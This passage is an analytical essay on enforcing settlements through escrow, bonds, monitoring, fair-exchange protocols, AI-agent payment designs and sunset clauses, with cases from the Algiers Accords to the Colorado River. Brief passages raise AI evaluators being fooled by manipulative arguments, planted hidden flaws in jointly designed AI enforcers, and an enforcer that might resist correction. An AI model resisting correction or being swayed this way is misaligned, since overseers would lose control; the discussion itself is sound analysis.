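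Both sides also complained about bad terms. Khamenei claimed that his negotiators had ignored his red lines on verifiable sanctions relief, although he had let the deal go ahead. American critics thought their negotiators had conceded too much for limits that would expire. Washington could act on its complaint because most of its concessions were easy to reverse. That reversibility gave some protection against a negotiator's mistakes, but it also let a new president cancel terms that his predecessor had knowingly accepted, and Iran had no way to insure itself against that.

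## What can escrow hold, and who can be trusted to hold it?

In January 1981, Iran was holding 52 Americans from the US embassy in Tehran, and the United States had frozen Iran's assets in response. Neither government trusted the other enough to go first, whether by freeing the hostages or releasing the money, so they made the exchange through escrow. Their intermediary, the Government of Algeria (1981), published the terms, which are known as the Algiers Accords.

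### The hostages and the money

An escrow arrangement needs a deposit, a condition for releasing it, someone to decide whether the parties have met the condition, and a rule for what happens if they never do. Under the Algiers Accords, the deposit was about $7.955 billion in Iranian cash, gold and securities, according to a 1986 opinion at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the Accords set up in The Hague. The United States moved these assets to the Bank of England, which held them in the name of Algeria's central bank. The condition was that all 52 American hostages had left Iran safely, and Algeria's government decided whether they had.

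Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If Iran cancelled, the assets would go back to the United States. If the United States cancelled, Iran could still collect by freeing the hostages within the 72 hours, so the United States couldn't withdraw the money while the hostages were on their way to the airport. They left on 20 January, the day the money reached London.

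This condition suited escrow unusually well, because Algeria only had to confirm that 52 people had left.

Once Algeria gave the instruction, $3.667 billion of Iran's money went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay bank loans, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Interlocutory Award* (1986). Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover disputed bank debts, which left about $2.87 billion for Iran.

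The loan fund turned out to be too large, partly because Iran had already paid some of the banks directly. By March 1986, the unspent money and its interest came to $485 million. Iran wanted it at once, while the United States argued that the two governments had to negotiate over it. The Tribunal relied on a general promise in the Accords to restore Iran's financial position "in so far as possible". In May 1987, more than six years after the hostages went home, it ordered the United States to hand over the excess. A clear rule about surplus funds might have prevented the dispute.

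### Holding a bond instead

The money in London was part of the exchange itself. A third party can instead hold a bond, which the party that posted it gets back unless it breaches the agreement. The Accords used something similar for Americans' legal claims against Iran. These totaled billions of dollars, and some claimants had obtained court orders tying up Iranian property. The United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to the Tribunal, but the claimants needed some assurance that Iran would pay if it lost.

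In August 1981, the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000). The bank put $1 billion of this into a security account and passed the rest to Iran. Awards to American claimants were paid from the account. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to top it up, and it could use the interest to do so. Anything left after the last award would go to Iran.

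Iran topped up the account for years. In November 1992, the balance fell to $254 million after some large awards, and Iran did not restore it. At a hearing in 1999, Iran argued that only two private claims remained, worth at most $62 million before interest, so the account already held more than enough. The Tribunal ruled against Iran. The two governments had chosen a fixed minimum, though they could have agreed on a guarantee that shrank as Iran paid its debts.

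The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal did not order Iran to pay, because it expected Iran to comply. When Iran still had not complied, the Tribunal formally requested compliance in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) but acknowledged that it could not enforce its decisions. It also refused an American request to suspend Iran's own claims until Iran paid.

The account still served its main purpose, since Iran could tell the Tribunal in 2003 that no private American claim was left unpaid. But a third party can guarantee only what it already holds. Iran could not withdraw the first $1 billion, whereas its duty to refill the account was an ordinary promise that it could break.

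In a 1983 article on the use of hostages in trade, the economist Oliver Williamson considered a supplier deciding whether to build equipment that is useful only for one customer's orders. If the customer posts a hostage, something valuable that it will lose by cancelling, the supplier can invest more safely. But the supplier may then be tempted to invent a breach and keep the hostage. Williamson therefore preferred hostages that matter to the giver but not to the holder, and suggested that a king who loves his two daughters equally should send the ugly one.

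The same problem arises when B posts a bond of 10 star systems that goes to A if B cheats. A can then gain 10 star systems by persuading an inspector that B cheated when it didn't. If the bond goes to someone else, A has no such reason to lie, but gets no compensation for a real breach. The Accords gave the money to the claimants, so a court had to test each claim.

### Weapons under the owner's key

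Some assets are too sensitive to give to anyone else. When Nepal's government and its Maoist rebels ended a ten-year civil war in November 2006, neither army was willing to surrender its weapons. The Maoists locked theirs in containers at seven main camps, where the United Nations registered about 3,500 weapons, and the national army stored an equal number of its own. Each side kept the key to its own containers and could take its weapons back, but not secretly, because the UN monitored the containers with cameras and alarms.

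The UN's monitoring in Nepal was weaker than escrow because the monitors could raise an alarm but couldn't stop anyone from taking the weapons, which is also why both armies could accept it. The UN mission left in January 2011, more than a year before Nepal's army took control of the Maoist weapons containers. The peace held in the meantime, which suggests that by then it depended on more than the monitoring.

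An alarm is useful only if someone can respond in time. If B unlocked a launch site 100 light years away from A, the alarm would take 100 years to reach A.

### Can two parties manage without a third?

Escrow agents charge fees and can be corrupt, so computer scientists have looked for ways to avoid them. Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties cannot guarantee a fair contract signing just by exchanging messages under a fixed procedure. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved a similar result for fair exchange in 1999.

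Suppose A and B want to swap passwords. One message must be the first to give its recipient enough information to work out the other side's password. The sender learns nothing by sending it, so if the recipient stops there, the recipient has gained a password and the sender has not.

This problem exists whatever the parties want, unlike the problem of the last tranche. A large enough bond can give B a reason not to stop early, but no sequence of messages can prevent B from stopping. A and B can reduce the advantage of stopping early by revealing their passwords one character at a time, so that whoever stops is only one character ahead. But a party with much more computing power could guess the remaining characters long before the other.

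In 1997, N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner proposed optimistic protocols, in which the third party acts only if something goes wrong. In one version, A sends B an encrypted copy of its password that only the third party can open, with a mathematical proof that the right password is inside. B checks the proof and sends its own password. If A then sends its password unencrypted, the third party isn't needed.

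If A goes silent after receiving B's password, B gives that password to the third party, who passes it to A and opens the encrypted copy for B. If B goes silent first, A can ask the third party to cancel, and the third party will then refuse to open the copy.

This works because the third party can produce A's password without A's help. Optimistic protocols can also work for things the third party can cancel, such as a bank payment, but the third party can't produce a star system for whoever was cheated. A and B might still swap the codes that control probes or power stations. The giver would keep a copy of each code, though, so the equipment would also have to stop accepting the old one.

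### Escrow when software does the buying

Many payments by AI agents involve no escrow. With x402, a payment system that Coinbase started, an agent can pay a website for data and get it in the same exchange. Basic x402 payments are final, which is fine for small purchases but riskier for a flight or a repair.

For larger purchases, designers are adapting the way hotels charge credit cards, authorising a payment first and capturing it later. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes a version that uses stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the value of a currency. The buyer's agent authorises a payment, and a program on a blockchain takes and holds the money. Once the seller delivers, an operator captures the payment by telling the program to pay the seller. If the seller can't deliver, the operator cancels the hold. If nobody acts before the hold expires,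 the buyer can take the money back without the operator's permission.

The seller needs a deadline earlier than the hold's expiry. If the hold expires at noon, an airline issues the ticket at 11:59 and the operator doesn't capture the payment in time, the buyer could end up with both the ticket and the money. The design stops the seller's system from issuing a ticket in the last few minutes. It allows 60 seconds to send the instruction, 120 seconds for the blockchain to include it and 30 seconds for differences between clocks. Including the time the blockchain needs to make the payment final, the margin is under five minutes. Parties a light year apart would need a margin of more than a year.

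The buyer and seller also agree beforehand on what counts as delivery.

| Evidence of delivery | Time to object after payment | Typical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| An outcome that anyone can check on the blockchain | None | Digital assets |
| A signed record from software connected to the seller's system | About 24 hours | Parcels, flights |
| The seller's own signed statement | About 72 hours | Repairs, custom orders |
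| The buyer's acceptance or an arbitrator's ruling | Not needed, because the seller is paid only afterwards | Freelance work |

A signed flight record establishes who claimed that the airline issued a ticket and when they claimed it. It does not prove the claim, but the buyer can then check it with the airline.

In a design that Mohammadkhani and colleagues published as a draft in August 2026, the escrow operator can't send the money wherever it likes, but it can pay the seller too early. The buyer would then need a refund, which comes from the seller's funds first and from the operator's own pool as a last resort. The pool is a kind of bond, and it can fail if it backs too many deals at once. Suppose a seller has used $90,000 of a $100,000 limit. A hundred simultaneous offers of $1,000 could each pass a check against that limit and together bring the total to $190,000. The design avoids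 this by reserving part of the limit each time the operator makes an offer. The researchers have not yet measured how well the design works.

Other designs give software a larger role in the release decision. *TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes paying an agent only when evidence of its work, such as an order receipt, passes checks fixed in advance. ERC-8183, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, assigns the decision to an evaluator. An AI agent in that role could judge work whose quality is subjective, but *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that this gives attackers a new target. An argument that fools A's delegate might also fool the evaluator, especially if both run on the same model.

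Even if each step in a payment is valid, the steps may not fit together. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) from Stripe and OpenAI. It uses Tamarin, a program that searches for a proof that a rule always holds in a model of a system, or for a sequence of permitted steps that breaks the rule. Of the 86 cases, 40 were previously undocumented findings (13 in x402, 12 in MPP, 10 in AP2 and 5 in ACP). The other 46 covered known problems or calibrated the method.

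In one x402 option, the buyer deposits money once and then pays with signed vouchers that the seller cashes later. The seller checks a voucher and delivers, but the buyer can withdraw the deposit before the seller cashes the voucher, so the deposit only looks like escrow. In MPP, a buyer who tried again after a successful payment and a failed delivery could pay twice. In AP2, the software could accept the wrong merchant if that merchant had the same name and website as the approved one and the approved merchant's ID was blank.

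Jiang and colleagues don't count the 40 findings as demonstrated weaknesses in live systems. They tested the new x402 findings on three implementations. Two had extra checks that blocked the voucher problem, but five other findings could be reproduced on all three. They also showed that adding a small rule fixed each problem in their models. For vouchers, the rule was to reserve the buyer's money before the seller delivers. A company can add such a rule after a few bad sales, but the parties to a settlement that transfers galaxies might not be able to correct a mistake afterward.

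### Wealth that nobody has yet

Escrow cannot hold wealth that a party does not have yet. In one of Forethought's examples, two great powers each control 10 units of resources today. Under an even split, each would eventually get 5,000, while a power that took everything would get 10,000. A power that broke the deal could therefore gain 5,000 units, but it would forfeit only 10 even if it had put everything it owns today into escrow.

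Escrow would work better if governments later auctioned the stars than if they gave them away. With an auction, two groups could put money in escrow now as stakes in a bet about the future, and the winner could spend it on bids. But if a government gave every citizen a free share, those shares might be worth far more than any money in escrow. The groups would have to promise part of their future shares instead, and Forethought doubts that courts would enforce such a promise while nobody knows whether the shares will exist. Between great powers, the promise would have the same weakness as Iran's promise to refill the security account.

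### A holder worth capturing

The more a third party holds, the more B gains by bribing, threatening or hacking it. Tranches reduce that gain because the third party never holds more than 10 of A's 100 units at once.

The parties can also divide control among several holders. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of giving in to B. If five holders each have a key and any three can release the asset, B needs to win over three of them, and the chance of this is under 1% if their weaknesses are unrelated. But if all five rely on the same AI model, whatever works on one will probably work on the rest, and the chance rises to about 10%.

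An escrow holder must be able to stop B from taking the asset by force. For a deal between the United States and China, Forethought considers a jointly built military strong enough to deter either country from breaking the terms. Whoever captured this force could dominate everyone else, so Forethought suggests that AI systems could control it. Both countries would design these systems together, which could in principle make the systems' motivations easy to verify and impossible to tamper with.

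That would require much better inspection than anyone can do now. Inspectors can't yet reliably tell what a rival's chips are computing, and here they would have to predict what an AI would do in a conflict it had never faced. Joint design also gives each side's engineers a chance to plant a hidden flaw. If the inspectors missed something, an enforcer strong enough to overrule both countries might also be able to resist correction. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some mix of mechanisms could enforce such a deal, but it admits that leaders may find them too strange or untested to accept.

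Each country could instead post a bond against itself. Forethought imagines AI-controlled systems that would damage their own country if it broke the deal. This would remove the need for a joint army, but each side would still have to verify that the other's system would carry out the damage.

### When the terms are the problem

A perfectly trustworthy holder, like a perfect inspector, would not question the 30 units that A's delegate accepted. The Claims Tribunal likewise did not question the $500 million minimum. Iran may have promised more security than the remaining claims required, but the Tribunal would not rewrite terms that both governments had freely accepted.

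A's best chance is to discover the mistake before the release. Until Algeria certified that the hostages had left, either government could cancel by giving notice for any reason, including second thoughts about the terms. A and B could include a similar right before each tranche, but B could then use it for hold-up by threatening to cancel after A has spent heavily on preparing for the next tranche. Under Mohammadkhani and colleagues' design, once the buyer's agent has authorised a payment, the buyer can't take the money back on its own until the hold expires, even if it soon realises that the agent agreed to pay double.

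## Do sunset and review clauses let a party out of a bad bargain?

A sunset or review clause gives a principal that dislikes its terms a date on which to ask for better ones, even if it can't show breach or fraud. How much this helps depends on what the parties have already used up by then and on what happens if the side that prefers the old terms refuses to change them.

### Expiry, review, withdrawal and escape

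A sunset clause ends an agreement for everyone, while a review changes nothing unless the parties agree. A withdrawal clause lets one party leave alone, usually after giving notice. Any member of USMCA, the North American trade agreement, can leave on six months' notice. An escape clause lets a party set a rule aside for a while without leaving. For example, the 2007 federal rules for the Colorado River allowed the government to depart from them in "extraordinary circumstances", such as a danger to a dam.

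Withdrawal is the strongest protection against bad terms, because a party doesn't have to wait for a set date or get anyone's consent. But it can also end deals worth keeping. Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025), in *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, modelled a deal that favours one of two parties, though neither knows which at first. Both learn from experience, and either can end the deal at any moment. Each stays as long as it is hopeful enough that the deal favours it. Bowen and colleagues found that such deals nearly always last too long or end too soon.

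Suppose a deal leaves B better off by 14 a year and A worse off by 4. Together they gain 10, but A will leave once it learns that it is losing, unless B shares some of the gain. In the model, vaguer terms slow this learning and make the deal last longer. A party that suspects it has the better side of the deal therefore has a reason to keep the terms vague.

### What happens if the talks fail

Suppose A's delegate again accepts 30% when B would have agreed to half, but the deal covers only 20 of the 100 units, the ones the parties can reach in the first 20 years. A gets 6 units instead of 10, so it loses 4 units through the mistake rather than 20. The two sides then negotiate over the other 80.

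Each party will compare any offer with what it would get if the talks failed. The table shows three fallback rules, assuming that the parties reach a deal and split the gains from it equally. If the deal simply lapses, B is stronger, and a scramble for the 80 units would waste 24 of them.

| Fallback rule | If talks fail (A / B) | Likely new deal (A / B) | A's total from all 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
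| The old shares continue | 24 / 56 | 24 / 56 | 30 |
| The deal lapses, and each side takes what it can | 8 / 48 | 20 / 60 | 26 |
| The parties return to their position before the deal, in which neither could use a unit without the other's consent | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 46 |

If the old shares continue, B has no reason to offer more, and A is no better off than if it had signed the bad deal for all 100 units. If the deal lapses, A ends up with less than the bad deal would have given it. Only the third rule gets A out of the bad deal, and even then A doesn't recover the first 4 units.

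The third rule gives each side a veto, so a side that can hold out longer while the units sit idle can demand more than half. It would also let B reopen a deal that had been fair to both.

### Why so many treaties have end dates

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *The Continent of International Law*, she reports that the typical treaty has a limited term. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones have one. This is surprising if states make their promises credible by limiting their own future choices, as scholars of international relations commonly assume.

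In a 2001 paper, *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos modeled states that expect to gain from cooperating but don't know how the gains will be divided until they have lived under the agreement. The more uncertain they are, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation. Without that option, a state that might lose out could refuse to sign.

When results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement, the parties learn little from them, so reviewing and renegotiating it is less likely to be worth the effort. In a 2005 paper, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos tested related predictions on a random sample of agreements. States limited an agreement's duration more often when they faced more uncertainty and were more averse to risk, and less often when doing so was burdensome.

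The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 raised prices by giving each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and expected to deserve larger shares later. A limited term with renegotiation let both groups sign.

This work is better at explaining why governments choose limited terms than at showing whether those terms let a party out of a bad bargain. The states in Koremenos's model are also equally uncertain, whereas a B that has manipulated A's delegate will want the longest term it can get. A principal could treat B's insistence on a long term as a warning, though B may have an innocent reason, such as an investment that takes decades to pay off.

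A principal also has to discover that its terms are bad. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, studied treaties in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. They argue that governments renegotiate when they learn about the legal and political consequences of what they signed, particularly through arbitration. A government notices when an investor takes it to arbitration, but community A, which receives its 30% on time every year, would have no comparable warning.

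### A river divided in 1922

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. In 1922, the states signed a compact that gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year each to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep, or about 1,230 cubic metres. A 1944 treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 million acre-feet a year.

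The negotiators of 1922 assumed an average Colorado River inflow of 18 million acre-feet, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*. The true figure is much lower. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) gives the natural flow at Lees Ferry, Arizona, where engineers measure nearly all of the river's supply.

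| | Million acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Inflow assumed in 1922 | 18 |
| Water promised to the two basins and Mexico | 16.5 |
| Average natural flow at Lees Ferry, 1906–2025 | 14.6 |
| Average natural flow at Lees Ferry, 2000–2025 | 12.3 |

Tributaries below Lees Ferry add only about half a million acre-feet.

The equal division of water became unequal in practice. Under federal operating criteria from 1970, the government aims to release at least 8.23 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell, the reservoir just above Lees Ferry, to users downstream. At the average flow since 2000, that would leave about 4.1 million for the Upper Basin, a little over half of its promised 7.5 million.

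Both sides relied on the same mistaken estimate, so nobody had to trick the Upper Basin's delegates into the bargain. Climate change has since added to the problem by reducing the snowpack and increasing evaporation, as Gardner (2026) notes in *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water*. Even a careful negotiator in 1922 could hardly have foreseen a flow of 12.3 million acre-feet.

The compact has no expiry date. The states can end it only by unanimous agreement, and even then, its tenth article preserves the rights it created. Any state that benefits from the compact can therefore block a change.

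The delegates could have protected both basins without an expiry date by dividing the river in percentages. In 2025, federal officials explored a similar rule with the states, under which Lake Powell would release 65% of the average natural flow of the previous three years. With an average of 12.3 million acre-feet, the release would be 8 million. If the average fell to 9 million, the release would drop to about 5.9 million, and no one would have to reopen the deal.

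### Rules that ran out in 2026

From 1999 to 2007, drought reduced the water stored in the Colorado River's reservoirs from 94% of capacity to 54%. The seven states recommended temporary rules instead of reopening the compact, and the federal government adopted them in December 2007. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Interim Guidelines for Lower Basin Shortages and Coordinated Operations* (2008) describes a consensus that the rules should last for a "long—but not permanent—period" so that everyone could gain experience. The rules tied cuts in the Lower Basin to the level of Lake Mead, its main reservoir. They would govern the dams through 2026, with a formal review starting by the end of 2020.

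Two details made the temporary rules easier to accept. Releasing water under them would not prejudice any state's legal position, so a state could try an arrangement without giving up its claim to something better. And users who had saved water in Lake Mead could withdraw it until 2036, ten years after the main rules ended. Otherwise, they would have had a reason to drain their accounts before those rules expired.

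A long trial also made sense because the river's flow varies so much from year to year. Annual flow at Lees Ferry has ranged from 5 million to 23 million acre-feet. Suppose flow in a typical year is 4 million above or below the average, and each year is independent of the last. A five-year average would then typically be off by about 1.8 million, and a 20-year average by about 0.9 million. Flow since 2000 has been 2.3 million below the long-run average. Negotiators could easily mistake a gap of that size for bad luck after five years, but not after twenty.

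The states and the federal government added further measures before the deadline, in 2014, 2019 and 2024, but the reservoirs kept falling. By August 2026, Lakes Powell and Mead together held 12.5 million acre-feet, less than at any time since Powell began to fill in 1963.

Talks on new rules lasted about four years and failed. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts in all seven states. The Upper Basin states answered that their users already take less water whenever snowfall is low.

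The fallback under the 2007 rules was a return to the earlier operating criteria. According to the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026), Lake Powell would then normally have released 8.23 million acre-feet a year, and the Lower Basin would have faced cuts of at most 600,000 acre-feet. That fallback was comfortable for the Lower Basin, but the reservoirs held too little water to sustain it.

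The government therefore announced in June that it would instead impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree, according to Myskow's *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026). It imposed the plan on 21 August, with detailed rules for only the first two years. These rules cut the Lower Basin's use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, about twice the most it would have lost under the written fallback. Arizona loses 27.1% of its normal allocation, Nevada 16.7% and California 10%, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). The three states must also save and store at least another 700,000 acre-feet. Later rules could cut the Lower Basin's use by up to 3 million acre-feet, according to Holland & Hart's *Interior Releases Colorado River ROD and Inaugural Guidelines* (2026).

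The failed talks thus put the immediate burden on the Lower Basin (von Kaenel 2026, *Feds impose Colorado River cuts as reservoirs hit record lows*). If the Upper Basin's negotiators expected this, they had little reason to offer much. A fallback rule influences a negotiation only if the parties believe someone will apply it.

The new operating year began on 1 October, but the rules may not last two years. Nevada sued on 24 August, arguing among other things that the government had misapplied the law governing the river, including the 1922 compact. Arizona moved to join the case in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). In early November, the government asked for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

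The expiry date got the Upper Basin a better result for now, but it applied only to the temporary rules. The underlying compact is still in force, and because the temporary rules did not change any state's legal position, the states can now take the old dispute to court.

### Antarctica and North America

From 1991, 30 years after the Antarctic Treaty came into force, any government with a vote under it could call a conference to review it. No government did so that year, and they instead signed a protocol that banned mining.

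The fallback probably helped, because the treaty continued if no conference was held. The treaty had also frozen the dispute over territory by letting governments keep their existing claims while forbidding new ones. No government had spent the 30 years using Antarctica's minerals to become stronger than the rest, so none had much to demand or fear at the review date.

The United States declined in July to extend USMCA, so the existing terms continue with yearly reviews but lapse in 2036 unless all three countries renew them. An extension would have carried the agreement to 2042.

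Washington probably gained leverage from this, because it kept everything the agreement gives it and can now ask for more every year. Canada and Mexico also kept their access to the American market, but they depend on it more than the United States depends on theirs. A company choosing where to build a factory that will run for 20 years now has a reason to prefer the United States. Canada and Mexico can refuse American demands for years without losing the agreement, but they may lose some of that investment in the meantime.

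### A 20-year limit on deals about space

In Forethought's March 2026 essay on early agreements, Fin Moorhouse suggests a similar approach for a deal between great powers. The first agreement would cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years. The parties would commit to negotiating over the rest near the end of that period. This would limit the damage if they misjudged the first deal or their values changed.

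Moorhouse raises two objections to his own proposal. First, if one side has become more powerful by the time of the renegotiation, the new terms will reflect that. The parties will then lose much of what they could have gained from a longer deal made while neither knew who would become stronger. Second, if both sides know the deal will soon expire, they may race for the strongest bargaining position, which could make the original deal break down.

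The first objection fits USMCA fairly well, although the United States was already the strongest member when it signed. The review gave it a scheduled opportunity to use that strength. The government that controlled the dams on the Colorado dictated the terms there, and its power did not come from the expiring rules. The coffee agreement complicates the objection, because the African producers wanted renegotiation precisely because they expected to grow. A limited term favours whichever side is rising. Two powers that each have an even chance of rising may both accept a limited term, but the side that falls behind will wish it had insisted on permanent terms.

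Racing is harder to find in these cases. There was little to race for in Antarctica, and those who saved Colorado River water could keep it after the deadline. New START, the nuclear treaty that lapsed in February 2026, is closer to what Moorhouse fears, since its expiry left nothing to stop either side from adding warheads.

A race to become stronger could waste half of what the parties are dividing. Suppose A and B will divide 100 units in proportion to what each has spent on becoming stronger. If either spends 25 units, the other's best response is to spend 25 too. They then divide the 100 units equally, as they could have done without spending anything, and each is left with 25 instead of 50.

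If the old shares continued automatically, neither side could gain by racing, but A could not escape its delegate's bad bargain. Requiring mutual consent for the remaining units would avoid both problems, provided each side could still stop the other from taking them. The parties should therefore choose the fallback rule when they sign, before either knows which of them will be stronger.

That condition is much harder to meet in space than in Antarctica. B could use its 14 units from the first period to build probes or weapons, and by year 20 it might be able to ignore A's refusal. The first deal would have to limit both the size of B's share and how B uses it. Otherwise, a delegate that gives away too much in the first period could also leave its principal unable to refuse in the second.

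## What is lost by keeping a settlement open?

If A and B divide only what they can reach in the first 20 years, A gets a chance to correct a bad bargain when they divide the rest. But neither side will want to invest in resources it may not be allowed to keep, and whichever side is ahead by year 20 may no longer want to share. Sometimes these problems do more harm than the mistakes an open settlement would let the parties correct.

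### Insurance against losing a race

In his essay for Forethought, Moorhouse uses a simple model to argue for binding early. In the model, the United States and China are in a race that one of them will win outright, leaving the winner with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. Both value resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 10,000 units are worth 4 and 1 unit is worth 0.

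If the United States has a chance p of winning, the race is worth 4p to it on average. A guaranteed 10^(4p) units would be worth exactly as much, so this is the least it would accept in a deal. China wins with probability 1 − p, so the least it would accept is 10^(4(1−p)) units. A deal can share out all 10,000 units, and what remains after both minimums is the surplus:

Surplus = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p))

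| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

If each side had an even chance of winning, it would be so afraid of ending up with 1 unit that it would accept any share above 1% of the total. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91%.

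Waiting for better information about the odds reduces the surplus on average. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance today, and next month's news will move this to either 70% or 90%. The two must be equally likely, because if both governments expected the odds to rise, they would already have raised their estimate. The surplus would then be 9,353 or 6,016, an average of 7,685, compared with 8,409 today. The average falls because a move towards even odds adds less to the surplus than an equal move away from them subtracts, whatever the starting odds.

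The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the United States would get about 5,790 units today but could expect about 6,150 next month, while China's share would fall from about 4,210 to 3,850. China could avoid the delay by offering 6,200 now and keeping 3,800. Both would prefer that to waiting, since it also spares them a month of risk.

A short delay does less harm than the surplus figures suggest, however. A deal signed next month would still divide all 10,000 units, so the parties would lose only the certainty about their shares. Suppose they start at even odds and the news will put one of them ahead by 90 to 10. The surplus will fall by more than a third, but if they then split it equally, the leader gets 6,989 units and the other side 3,011. Before the news, each side values an even chance of either share as highly as a guaranteed 4,587 units,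 so by waiting it loses about 413 of the 5,000 it could have had. If they wait until the race is over, there is no deal, and the loss by the same calculation is 4,900. Most of the danger in waiting is therefore that the parties will miss the last chance to sign.

A settlement that the parties can reopen after the race has the same weakness, because the winner would have no reason to renew it.

### What the early-deal argument assumes

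The result depends heavily on how the parties value resources. If both valued each additional unit as much as the last, a 50% chance of 10,000 units would be as good as a guaranteed 5,000, and a deal would create no surplus, whatever the odds. A group that wants as much wellbeing as the universe can hold may value resources in nearly this way. If so, it would have little reason to hurry into such a deal to protect itself.

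The two sides also have to agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and no division can satisfy both. Waiting for evidence both sides accept might then make a deal possible. The deal also has to hold after one side learns it would have won and could double its 5,000 units by breaking its word.

The model also leaves out delegates' mistakes, which can be larger when the surplus is larger. At even odds, the race is worth 100 units to a delegate's principal. If the delegate accepts 500, the principal may well be pleased, though an even split would have given it another 4,500. At 99%, the whole surplus is 879 units, so neither side can lose more than that through bad bargaining. So when a deal is most valuable, an outwitted delegate can also give away the most and still leave its principal no worse off than without a deal.

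### The value of waiting

Environmental economists made the opposing case in the 1970s, about wild land. A government that preserves a valley this year can still dam it next year, but it can't get the valley back after flooding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that a government which expects to learn more about the valley's value should be slower to develop it, even if it doesn't mind risk, because preserving the valley lets it use what it learns. The OECD credits the idea jointly to them and to the French economist Claude Henry, who published on the same effect that year.

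Suppose A can make an irreversible transfer that has a 70% chance of gaining it 40 and a 30% chance of losing it 60. Signing now is worth 28 − 18 = 10 on average. If A instead waits for a review that will reveal which outcome to expect, it can sign only if the outcome is good, so waiting is worth 28 on average. Even if the delay reduces the gain by a fifth, waiting is worth 22.4, more than twice as much as signing now. Signing now is better only if the delay would reduce the gain by more than about 64%.

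This advantage comes entirely from learning. If A waited and learned nothing, it would sign anyway and get 8. The information is worth 14.4 to A once it has decided to wait, while waiting for the information is worth 12.4 more than signing now. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that economists have used the term "option value" for both quantities. The first is the most A should give up for the review once it has decided to wait. A should wait only if the second is positive.

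An imperfect review can still justify waiting. If it correctly identifies good and bad transfers 80% of the time, waiting is worth about 15. Waiting breaks even with signing now when the review is right about two times in three. But if A asks the delegate that negotiated the transfer whether it was a good idea, and the delegate repeats its original mistake, A loses value by waiting and learns nothing.

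The arguments for signing early and for waiting depend on different kinds of uncertainty. The two powers gain from a deal because neither knows which of them will win, and that gain disappears when they find out. A gains from a review because it doesn't know what the terms are worth to it, and it can act on what it learns only if it hasn't yet made the transfer. The parties could therefore fix their percentage shares before either knows who will be stronger, and choose particular star systems after each has had time to study them. This would not help a party whose delegate had misjudged the percentages.

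### Hold-up

An open settlement also gives the other side a chance to demand more. Suppose A can spend 30 units on a relay station that would make its deal with B worth another 50, but the station is useless without B's cooperation. If the terms are fixed and A keeps the whole benefit, A gains 20 by building it. If B can reopen the terms once the station is finished, and the two then split the 50 equally, A gets 25 and loses 5, because it can't recover the 30 it spent. A can foresee this hold-up, so it doesn't build the station, and the gain of 20 is lost.

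Writing "no renegotiation" into the contract may not solve the problem. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, observe that nobody can write a contract that covers everything that might happen. The parties might include a procedure for revising the terms, but they can always agree to replace the contract, which severely limits what such a procedure can do. In the relay example, B might refuse to cooperate until A consents to new terms, and a court that can't tell who is responsible for the stalemate may be unable to help.

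Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean met this problem on a large scale when they hired private companies to run water systems, roads, ports and railways. Guasch (2004), in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions*, examined more than 1,000 of these contracts, awarded between 1985 and 2000. The parties had renegotiated 30% of them. Excluding telecommunications, where governments had mostly sold the companies outright, the rate was 41.5%. It was 55% in transport and 74% in water and sanitation. These figures do not count tariff changes already scheduled in the contracts.

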